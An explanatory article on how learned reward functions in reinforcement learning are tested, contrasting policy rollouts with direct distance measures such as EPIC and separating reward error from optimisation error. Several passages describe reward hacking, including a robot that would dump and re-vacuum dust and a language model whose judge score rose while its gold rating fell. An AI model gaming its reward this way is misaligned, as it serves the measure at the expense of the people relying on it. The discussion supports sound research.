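# Evaluating learned reward functions by their distance to a reference reward instead of by training policies on them

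## Learned rewards and the usual way of testing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. A reward function sets the reward by assigning a number to each thing the agent can do. In a game, the score can usually serve as the reward function. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write a good one, so researchers infer it from human data. To check whether this learned reward is right, most researchers train an agent on it and judge what the agent does. A smaller body of work, mostly since 2020, trains no agent and instead measures how far the learned reward is from a reference reward, the reward function used as the standard.

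### The basic terms

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment moves it to a next state. The state, action, and next state together make up a transition, and the reward function gives each transition a number. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of the possible next states, given the current state and action.

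Suppose a cleaning robot starts in the hall of a small flat. It can wait in the hall, which earns a reward of 0. It can go and tidy the study, which earns 4 and ends the run. Or it can go to the kitchen, which earns 0, and clean there on the next step, which earns 10 and ends the run.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go to the study" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in the hall between the study and the kitchen. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

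R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here s and a are the state and action at each step. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the study is worth 4 and the kitchen is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the 10 arrives one step later. The return of a policy is the expected value of this sum, so the coin-tossing policy has a return of 6.5. Chance in the environment also affects the return. If the kitchen door jammed on one attempt in five and ended the run, the kitchen policy would have a return of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, even though the rewards were the same.

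An optimal policy is one with the highest possible return. Regret is the return, measured by the reference reward, that the agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one. When the door works, the robot that always tidies the study has a regret of 9 − 4 = 5, and the coin-tosser has a regret of 2.5.

### Why rewards are learned, and from what

Writing a reward by hand is harder than it looks. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car beside it, and −1 for the opposite. But this reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each addition needs tuning against the others. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning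 a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for these tasks would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often yields an agent that scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

The argument for learning a reward, rather than copying a human expert's behaviour, is that a reward transfers better to new environments. A small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, as Arora and Doshi point out, whereas the reward still describes what the expert was trying to achieve and can be used to train a new policy.

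The oldest source of data is demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded behaviour, assumes the expert was acting well by some unknown reward, and looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms and identified the central difficulty, that many rewards fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Later methods add an assumption to choose among the candidates. The maximum-entropy version, described in the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), assumes the expert produces a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Better trajectories are then more likely but not certain, and the learner picks the reward that makes the recorded ones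 most probable. The Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over rewards rather than choosing one.

Preferences are the second source, and they help where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot perform it. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their model assumes that the odds of choosing one clip over another depend exponentially on the difference in summed reward:

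P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(sum₁) / (exp(sum₁) + exp(sum₂))

A clip whose rewards add up to 2 more than the other clip's should therefore be chosen about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the learned reward until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

A third group of methods uses reward labels, numbers that people attach to behaviour directly. The simplest way to learn from them is regression, which minimises the squared gap between the predicted and given numbers. However, people label inconsistently. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had annotators draw a curve between 0 and 1 over a video of a robot arm to show how far the task had progressed at each moment. Annotators agreed on which moments were better than others but not on the overall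 scale, so the team trained the reward mostly on order. Where the curve put one frame more than 0.2 above another, the learned reward had to put it at least 0.1 above. Christiano and colleagues tried regression with exact totals from the benchmark's own reward in place of human scores. On simulated robots, it did much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, where they clipped the rewards, neither method was consistently better.

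### Rollout evaluation

Whatever the data, the usual test of the result is the same. A rollout is a run of a policy in the environment, and the test, rollout evaluation, has three steps, which Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, list much as follows:

1. Learn a reward from the data, keeping the reference reward hidden from the learner.
2. Train a policy to maximise the learned reward, with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
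3. Run the policy and add up what it earns under the reference reward.

A high score in the third step counts in favour of the learned reward. Researchers usually judge whether a score is high by comparing it with the score of a second policy trained on the reference reward itself.

Christiano and colleagues followed this procedure, except that they ran the first two steps together, collecting new comparisons while the policy trained. They used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid each task's own reward from the agent. They then plotted how much of the hidden reward the agent earned against how much ordinary reinforcement learning earned when trained directly on that reward. With 700 comparisons, the agent nearly matched ordinary training on the robotics tasks; results on the games were more mixed. Some behaviours, such as a one-legged simulated robot doing backflips,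 had no existing reward, so they could only watch the trained agent and show videos of it. This is also rollout evaluation, with a person's judgement in place of the reference reward.

In problems small enough to solve exactly, the second step needs no trial and error. The researcher computes the optimal policy for the learned reward and reports that policy's regret under the true reward, which this literature calls the expected value difference. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks its methods by this measure, on a standard test world where the reward depends on distance to coloured objects.

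Newer methods that have a language model write the reward as code use the same loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of such a method, Eureka, on a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and a standard algorithm trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the reward that produced the best policy and passed it back to the language model for revision.

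### Why it became the default

Arora and Doshi give two reasons why the field did not settle on comparing the learned reward with the reference reward number by number, although this looks simpler. The cleaning robot example illustrates both. Suppose one method learns a reward that is ten times too large everywhere, and another gets everything right except that it gives a reward of 1 for each step of waiting in the hall.

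| | Reference reward | Tenfold reward | Waiting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tidy the study | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Optimal policy | clean the kitchen | clean the kitchen | wait for ever |
| Regret of that policy | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Straight-line distance from the reference | 0 | 96.9 | 1 |

The tenfold reward is wrong by up to 90 on a single transition, but it does no harm because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policy. The waiting reward is wrong by 1 on one transition, but the robot can collect that 1 at every step forever. Discounted at 0.9, this adds up to 10, which is more than the 9 from the kitchen, so the robot never leaves the hall. Plain distance therefore rates the tenfold reward as worse, even though only the waiting reward changes what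 the robot does.

Arora and Doshi then consider comparing policies by counting the states in which the learned reward's policy and the expert's policy take different actions. This also fails, because one wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the whole task. They conclude that one should measure regret, the difference between what the two policies earn under the true reward.

Testing learned rewards through policies is also practical because the rewards come in different forms, such as a weighted sum of a few features or a neural network, and their parameters have no common meaning. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the expected value difference for this reason, since it puts all methods on one scale without comparing the rewards themselves. Most users also learn a reward in order to obtain a policy. Yu and colleagues call evaluation by policy performance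 "widely adopted".

### Comparing the rewards themselves

The alternative drops the second and third steps, so no policy is trained. One collects a set of transitions, evaluates the learned reward and the reference reward on each, and computes a distance between the two lists of numbers. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) presented this as the first quantitative method of its kind. Its distance, EPIC, avoids the problem with the tenfold reward by first removing differences that cannot change the optimal policy, including scale and a kind of added bonus called potential shaping.

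Gleave and colleagues say only that they "believe" they were first, and they were right to be cautious. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already reported the plain distance between learned and true rewards, along with the regret of the resulting policies, on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Other groups had drawn scatter plots of the returns that two rewards give to the same trajectories. Gleave and colleagues added a distance designed to ignore harmless differences between rewards, and a proof that relates this distance to regret.

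Published work now mostly reports direct comparisons of rewards alongside results from trained policies. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns rewards that a vision-language model computes from images, reports both the EPIC distance to the true reward and the progress of policies in training. Some researchers compare rankings instead of reward values. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill learn rewards for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving, and measure how similarly the learned and true rewards order 500 trajectories. The first benchmarks for the reward models used to train chatbots set classification tasks, such as giving the better of two answers the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also examines how well scores on such tasks track the results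 of training a language model on the reward.

### Two ways for a test to be wrong

Any of these tests can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a good learned reward that fails the test, and a false positive is a bad one that passes. Judging the robot's two learned rewards by plain distance would produce both errors, a false negative by rejecting the tenfold reward and a false positive by accepting the waiting reward.

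Both terms depend on what "good" means. Regret is a workable standard, by which a learned reward is good if its optimal policies lose little return under the reference reward. But regret depends on the dynamics as well as the rewards, as the jammed kitchen door showed. The same learned reward can be good in the flat where it was tested and bad in the flat next door, so we can't call a verdict false without saying which environments the reward is meant for.

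## How testing a reward by training a policy gives wrong verdicts

A rollout test measures a policy, which depends on the training algorithm and the environment as well as on the reward. A good reward can therefore fail the test because the algorithm did badly, and a bad one can pass because its flaws have little effect in the test environment.

### Good rewards that fail

Suppose the cleaning robot has to pass through twenty rooms to reach the kitchen. Each room has two exits, and taking the wrong one ends the run. The learned reward is identical to the reference reward, giving 10 for cleaning the kitchen and 0 for everything else. A robot that starts out choosing exits at random will reach the kitchen about once in a million runs. Its average run lasts two steps, so a budget of a million training steps allows about half a million runs. More often than not, the robot never receives a reward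 to learn from, and the test wrongly rejects the learned reward.

Rewards given only on completion are common in robotics. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses them as its example of a reward that matches the designer's intent but is hard to optimise. The outcome of training can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance events. A robot rewarded only for reaching the kitchen might get there by chance early in training with one seed and never reach it with another.

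Potential shaping would solve the robot's problem. If each room has a potential that rises towards the kitchen, shaping rewards every correct exit immediately without changing the best policy. With ideal shaping, the learner only has to look one step ahead, as Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *EvIL*. But inverse reinforcement learning does not favour rewards that are easy to learn from. Many of its methods fit the reward by comparing the expert's total reward with the learner's, and shaping cancels out of that comparison. A method can therefore recover the right reward in a form that takes far longer to optimise. With a fixed training budget, the test can then pass one reward and fail an equivalent one.

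A reward's scale causes similar trouble because it affects which hyperparameters (the training algorithm's settings) work well. The tenfold reward has the same best policies as the reference, but a learning rate (the size of each update) that suits rewards of up to 10 may be too large for rewards of up to 100. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) normalised their learned rewards partly so that one set of hyperparameters would work for all of them.

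Policies trained on a learned reward can score higher than policies trained on the true reward, even when the true reward is used to score both. Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to travel round a wall to a goal, and a second version of the maze with the wall moved. They trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the second maze, policies trained on the true reward had an average return of −6.59 over nine seeds. Policies trained on a reward learned from preferences averaged −5.04, and the 95 per cent intervals did not overlap. Both figures are returns under the true reward, so the best policy for the true reward must score at least as well as any other. PPO had not found that policy, so a test with a pass mark of −5.04 would have wrongly rejected the true reward.

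### Different rewards with the same best policy

False positives have several causes, the simplest being that many rewards lead to the same behaviour in any one environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to state B, and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent that can reach all three goes to A, just as it would under the user's ranking, so its regret is zero. More rollouts in the same environment will not reveal the mistake, because a well-trained agent never has to choose between B and C. If A then becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

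In that example a destination disappears. A smaller change can be enough, as Gleave and colleagues show with two rewards on a three-by-three grid, which they call Path and Cliff. When every move goes where the agent intends, both rewards have the same best policy, a walk along the middle row. Under Cliff, however, the middle row runs beside a drop that costs 4. If the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction, the best policy for Cliff moves up to the top row and accepts a penalty of 1 to stay clear of the edge. On a rough count, which ignores discounting and slips along the detour, this pays once the total chance of falling exceeds one in four. The best policies for Path and Cliff then differ, and a test on the non-slippery grid would have given no warning. (EPIC, which runs from 0 to 1, puts the two rewards 0.27 apart.)

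### Policies trained alongside the reward

Many methods train a reward and a policy together, and researchers have often judged the reward by how that policy performs. This can make a poor reward look excellent.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is one such method. It alternates between training a reward network to score the expert's behaviour above the current policy's and training the policy, known as the generator, to earn more of that reward. Sapora and colleagues contrast this with older methods, which trained a policy to completion on each new reward before revising the reward, so every reward had to be usable for training a policy. Newer methods save time by improving the policy only a little in each round, so their final reward only had to slightly improve a policy that was already close to the expert.

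Gleave and colleagues trained fresh policies on two frozen AIRL rewards for PointMaze, one that depends only on the state and one that also depends on the action. All the returns below are under the true reward.

| Reward used in training | Generator | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
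| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL rewards look about as good as the true reward when judged by their generators, the policies AIRL trained alongside them. But new policies trained from scratch on these rewards did terribly, even in the maze where AIRL had learned the rewards, and even though Gleave and colleagues had run AIRL with five seeds and kept the one with the highest true return. This is probably because the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generator made and unreliable on others. A new policy starts by moving more or less at random, so it spends its early training on those other transitions. Sapora and colleagues found the same failure on a range of simulated control tasks.

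McKinney and colleagues tested whether rewards learned from preferences could train a new policy as well as the one trained during reward learning. They call the original policy the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips for comparison. After learning a reward, they froze it, trained a new policy (the relearner) from a random start, and compared the two policies' returns under the true reward. A program that knew the true reward compared the clips in place of people.

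Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five relearners on each reward. Longer training made the samplers better and the relearners worse. Someone who judged the rewards by the samplers would have chosen the 8-million-step rewards, which were the worst for training new policies.

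McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips caused the problem. Most clips in the 8-million-step data they examined showed good running, because a well-trained sampler runs well almost all the time. The 1-million-step data also included bad and mediocre running. A reward fitted mostly to good running may give little guidance to a policy that has just started training.

In a second experiment, the team could see the fault in the reward itself. The environment was a grid of two rooms joined by a narrow gap, with a reward for staying in the inside room. The samplers mostly stayed inside, so the data held little about the outside room, and single networks sometimes gave falsely high rewards there. Some relearners trained on a single network's reward did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks,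 every relearner at least matched its sampler. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so testing them would not have revealed the difference. In this grid the team computed the relearner's policy directly from the reward, so bad luck in training cannot explain the failures.

The HalfCheetah result is harder to interpret because the relearners there trained by trial and error. Their returns would be just as poor if the reward had an excellent best policy that a relearner starting from scratch could not find. Such a reward is good by the standard of regret, so the relearner's failure would itself be a false negative. The effect is also not universal, since McKinney and colleagues saw no significant harm to relearners from longer sampler training in a smaller grid.

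Later work suggests that relearning failures are avoidable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction to it from preferences. With relearning failures in mind, the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic rules and insulin dosing, with three seeds each. When training lasted as long as it had during the repair, the new policies came close to the best known return in all three tasks. One plausible reason is that much of each repaired reward is still a hand-written formula, which gives sensible values even where there are no preference data.

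Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then kept training. The results held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but in the insulin task the policy eventually got worse at controlling the patient's blood glucose. More training should raise the return under the repaired reward, or at least not lower it. If the true return meanwhile falls, the policy has probably found something that the repaired reward overvalues, and the reward passed earlier because training stopped before this happened. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible for users, but it means the favourable verdict applies to the reward only at that training length.

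### Learners that succeed under almost any reward

A strong learner can also hide a reward's faults. BIRD, the benchmark introduced in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, trains its robot-arm policies with PPO at default settings because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under "almost any reasonable reward", which would give good and mediocre rewards the same score. But weaker learners are also the most likely to fail on a good reward that is given only when the task is completed, so using one reduces the first kind of error but risks increasing the second.

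In an extreme case, random rewards improved a language model's performance on maths problems, where it would normally earn a reward for each correct answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. A rollout test on this model would therefore rate random rewards at nearly three quarters of the value of the true reward. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

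Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributes it to contamination, meaning that Qwen's earlier training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model of similar size. Another explanation is that a quirk of the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can help when the starting model can already produce useful behaviour, because some of the random updates happen to reinforce it. On all these accounts, the gain comes from the model and the training procedure, not from the reward.

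Training a policy can also miss faults in a reward that isn't random. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined a reward that trained good policies for the wrong reasons. In their environment, CoinFlipGoal, a goal appears at the top left or bottom right of a small grid, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it. They trained a network with exact labels to predict this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each move. They drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to each pixel. The maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture, although it would need the first, which shows where the goal is, to compute the reward as the environment does.

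They guessed that the network had found a shortcut. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, so the network could output 1 whenever no goal was visible. Hand-made pictures supported the guess. The output was close to 1 when the goal was deleted, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when a second goal was added, although the agent was standing on the first.

Policies trained on this reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a second environment, TwoGoals, where both goals are always present. The learned reward there was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, and that difference was enough for the policies to learn to reach goals. Passing the learned reward is therefore correct for these two environments. But Michaud and colleagues imagine a grid containing an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches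 it. Under the learned reward, the agent would go straight to that object and get a true return of zero.

They also tested rewards for Atari games. In Seaquest, the learned reward responded mainly to the score shown on the screen. When they removed the score from the picture, the reward became much noisier, and the return of a policy trained on it fell from 712 to 540. But the return of a policy trained on the true reward, which is the usual standard, fell further, from 1,746 to 934, although the game and its true reward were unchanged. The policy trained on the learned reward therefore rose from 41 to 58 per cent of the standard, even though the learned reward had lost its main cue. Some of this may be luck, but it shows that the standard can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the learned reward.

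### Cost and danger

Rollout tests are slow. Gleave and colleagues found that training one policy took about 16 minutes on PointMass, a very simple task in which a point moves along a line. At that rate, testing five rewards with three seeds each would take just over four hours. A quick version of EPIC compared the same five rewards in 17 seconds, though their more precise version took nearly two hours. Harder tasks take far longer. For HumanoidBench, which uses a simulated humanoid robot, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a total of about 2,200 GPU hours for 93 reward searches, or about a day each.

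With physical robots, people also have to run and score the trials. *CriticHack* (2026) compared two versions of Robometer, a reward computed from images, on a task with drawers. Each version had three training runs and 120 trials on the robot. The success rates were 17.5 per cent for the original and 18.3 per cent for the modified version, and even with that many trials, the 95 per cent interval for the difference extended about ten percentage points in either direction. Someone counting only successes would have judged the two rewards equal, but the policies failed in different ways. With the original reward, 24.2 per cent of trials ended with the wrong object, compared with 10.8 per cent with the modified one.

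Testing a reward this way also requires running the policy before anyone knows whether it is safe. One policy in the BIRD experiments learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That would have severely injured a real patient.

### The case for better rollouts

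Some of these objections matter only to people who want the reward itself. Someone who only needs a policy that works in one environment can keep the policy trained alongside the reward and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that a method used this way has learned a policy and should not count as reward learning.

Researchers who want a reusable reward can also make the rollout test stricter. Using more seeds reduces the influence of luck, as long as they do not keep only the run with the highest true return. Gleave and colleagues kept only that run for AIRL, and acknowledged that this favours the method. Researchers can also retrain a policy from scratch, which reveals rewards that worked only alongside their original policy, or train for longer than usual, which revealed the problem with the insulin reward.

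Rollouts can also reveal errors that a fixed set of test transitions misses, because training pushes a policy towards whatever behaviour the reward scores highest, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. In the two-room grid, the relearners exploited the false rewards in the outside room without being directed there. A comparison that used only transitions from the inside room would have missed those errors.

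Changing the environment helps catch rewards that merely share a best policy with the reference. Policies trained for the first PointMaze run straight into the wall in the second, so a reward can pass there only if a new policy trained on it finds the new route. But a transfer test catches only the errors that the chosen change exposes. TwoGoals was a transfer test, and the flawed reward passed it. Michaud and colleagues thought of the goal-removing object only after working out what the reward was responding to.

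Computing time also multiplies with the number of rewards, seeds and environments. Testing five rewards with nine seeds in two environments requires training 90 policies, which takes about a day at 16 minutes each, even on a task as easy as moving a point along a line. When a newly trained policy fails, its return alone does not show whether the reward or the training was at fault.

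## Separating reward error from optimisation error

A trained policy's regret has two parts, one due to the reward and one due to the training. Defining them takes three policies: the best policy for the reference reward, the best policy for the learned reward, and the policy that training produced. Let J stand for a policy's return under the reference reward. The trained policy's regret is then

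J(reference best) − J(trained) = [J(reference best) − J(learned best)] + [J(learned best) − J(trained)]

The first bracket is the reward error, the regret that would remain if someone optimised the learned reward perfectly. The second is the optimisation error, which arises when the training algorithm doesn't find the best policy for the learned reward. Both errors are measured with the reference reward, so they add up to the total regret.

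A rollout test measures only J(trained). A tester who also knows the best possible return can calculate the sum of the two terms, but not the size of each.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the best possible return is 10 and the learned reward is perfect, so its best policy also earns 10. If training goes badly and produces a policy that earns 3, the reward error is 0 and the optimisation error is 7.

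Now suppose a learned reward increases with every gram of dust the cleaning robot picks up. Early in training, the robot learns to clean the flat fairly well and gets a return of 8. But the best policy for this reward is to repeatedly empty the dust bag onto the floor and vacuum it up again, which gets a return of only 4. The reward error is 10 − 4 = 6, and the optimisation error is 4 − 8 = −4.

| | Perfect reward | Dust reward |
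|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 10 | 10 |
| Return of the learned reward's best policy | 10 | 4 |
| Return of the trained policy | 3 | 8 |
| Reward error | 0 | 6 |
| Optimisation error | 7 | −4 |
| Regret | 7 | 2 |

A rollout test ranks the dust reward higher because the policy trained on it has a regret of 2, against 7 for the other policy. Better training would reverse the order, lowering the dust policy's return from 8 to 4 and raising the other's from 3 towards 10.

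The reward error is never negative, because no policy earns more than the reference reward's best policy. The optimisation error can be negative, but never by more than the reward error, because their sum, the regret, can't fall below zero. A negative optimisation error therefore means that the reward is faulty, while a positive one can occur with a good or bad reward.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a real case that resembles the dust reward. A judge model supplied the reward for training a language model, and a separate "gold" evaluation served as the reference. Between training steps 320 and 460, the language model's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Nobody knows the best policy for this judge, so the two terms have no exact values here. But the policy was getting better at earning its training reward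 and worse by the reference. (The gold rating is itself a stand-in, so the fall does not prove that people would have liked the later answers less.)

### When the learned reward has several best policies

So far the learned reward has had a single best policy. Suppose instead that it matches the cleaning robot's original reference reward, except that it gives 9 instead of 4 for tidying the study. With a discount factor of 0.9, cleaning the kitchen is also worth 9, so the two policies tie. Under the reference reward, tidying the study earns 4 and cleaning the kitchen earns 9, so the reward error is 5 if tidying the study counts as the learned reward's best policy and 0 if cleaning the kitchen does.

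One solution is to take the worst of the tied policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) requires a reward distance to limit regret for every policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as the policy it replaces, so a tie counts against the learned reward. Another solution is to average the reference returns of all the tied policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this method but did not use it, because finding even one optimal policy was infeasible in their environments. The average also needs a rule about which policies to include, because a robot that chooses at random between the study and the kitchen is also following an optimal policy, whatever the probability of each choice.

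Using the worst of the tied policies is safer for a reward that other people will optimise with their own algorithms. Using the average is more useful for predicting what a learner that breaks ties at random will do. The choice of rule changes how the trained policy's regret divides between the two terms, but not the regret itself. If training happens to produce the kitchen policy, the worst-case rule gives a reward error of 5 and an optimisation error of −5, whereas using the best of the tied policies gives 0 for both. A careful report would therefore state which rule it uses, and give the full range of reward errors when that range is wide. For a reward of zero everywhere, the range covers every possible regret, because all policies tie.

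### Optimisation error when the reward is perfect

To observe optimisation error alone, one needs a reward known to have no reward error, such as the reference reward or any reward equivalent to it. Wulfe and colleagues trained policies on the reference reward and on an equivalent reward in Bouncing Balls, an environment where an agent has to reach a randomly placed goal while avoiding bouncing balls. The reference reward gives the agent a signal only when it is close to the goal. The equivalent reward adds potential shaping, so the agent also gets a signal whenever it moves towards or away from the goal.

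Measured by the true reward over five seeds, policies trained on the true reward had an average return of 9.61 (standard error 0.41), and policies trained on the shaped version averaged 12.0 (standard error 0.20). Since returns of 12.0 are possible, the policies trained on the true reward fell short of the best possible return by at least about 2.4, and all of that shortfall is optimisation error. The policies trained on the shaped reward may also have fallen short, since the best possible return is unknown.

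Shaping made no clear difference in the other environment, Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 82.4 and those trained on the shaped reward averaged 78.4, a gap within the noise between seeds. The reference reward in Reacher already penalises distance from the target, which probably left less for shaping to add.

In the previous section's PointMaze experiment, the preference-learned reward produced better policies than the true reward after the wall moved. The true reward has no reward error, so its policies' optimisation error was at least the gap between the two returns, −5.04 − (−6.59) = 1.55. Less training does not explain the gap, because Gleave and colleagues ran PPO with the same settings for a million steps on every reward. These returns are not enough to determine the preference-learned reward's reward error. In the original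 maze, its policies did slightly worse than the true reward's, but that difference could come from either reward error or optimisation error.

The same thing happens with language models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an existing reward model as the reference and made a copy that ranked all answers in the same order but scored them closer together. Both rank the same answer first for every prompt, so the copy has no reward error, ignoring the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. Yet when the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on the copy, the language model's reference reward rose much more slowly than when they trained it on learned rewards that ranked many answers wrongly.

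### What direct comparison adds

A direct comparison uses only two reward functions and a set of transitions, so an unlucky seed, an unsuitable learning rate or a short training budget can't affect the result. In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the true reward and its shaped version is zero, although the policies trained on them differ by 2.4 in return. Wulfe et al. and Skalse et al. both give this separation of reward from training as a reason for developing distances.

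Trained policies can still help collect the transitions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* computes EPIC on 1,024 transitions from competent policies, some scripted and some trained with PPO on the reference reward. If one of these policies were poor, the comparison would cover the wrong situations, but the values that the two rewards assign there would not depend on how well the policy had learned.

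The distance does not measure reward error, which is an amount of return and depends on what the best policies do in a particular environment. A distance summarises how much the two rewards disagree over many transitions, including some that no good policy would make. Gleave and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. Every policy there has the same expected return, so the reward error is zero for any learned reward, however far it is from the reference.

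Two rewards at almost the same distance can also have very different reward errors. In the tied robot example, lowering the learned reward for the study from 9 to 8.99 makes the kitchen the only best choice, so the reward error is 0. Raising it to 9.01 instead makes the study the only best choice, and the reward error is 5. Both rewards are wrong about the study by roughly 5, so any reasonable distance puts them about equally far from the reference. Under some conditions a small distance guarantees a limit on the regret, but it doesn't determine how far below that limit the reward error is.

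In very small problems, a computer can find the best policies and calculate the reward error directly, so a distance is not needed to separate the two errors. Skalse and colleagues did this for 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. This is rollout evaluation without the optimisation error. In larger environments, where nobody can calculate the best policy, a tester can use the distance together with the trained policy's return.

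### Reading distance and return together

| | High return | Low return |
|---|---|---|
| Small distance | The reward is probably good, at least in this environment. Next, repeat both measurements in a changed environment. | Either training failed or the comparison missed the transitions where the rewards differ. Next, train on the reference reward as a control, and recompute the distance on transitions from the trained policy. |
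| Large distance | Either the disagreement does not matter in this environment, or weak training is hiding a bad reward. Next, train for longer, then change the environment. | The reward is probably bad, though training may have failed as well. Next, examine the transitions on which the rewards disagree most, and run the control. |

Judging whether a distance or a return is small or large requires a baseline. Unrelated rewards have an EPIC distance of about 0.7. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checks this with random rewards on its own tasks and reports typical distances of 0.65 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.74 on a set of simulated movement tasks. For returns, the usual baseline is the return of a policy trained on the reference reward.

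Two of the PointMaze rewards from the previous section are easy to interpret because their distances from the true reward match how well new policies trained on them performed. On transitions from a random policy, the reward learned from labels had a distance of 0.036, and its new policies did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The state-only AIRL reward had a distance of 0.572, and its new policies did very badly. Results are harder to interpret when a low distance comes with poor policies or a high distance comes with good ones.

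Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to have a small distance from the true reward but produce policies with a low return. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. A random policy rarely goes there, so on its transitions Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than the reward learned from labels. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for the true reward. Someone who trusted the small distance would have attributed the low return to PPO rather than to the reward. On transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached the spot more often, the distance rose to 0.397.

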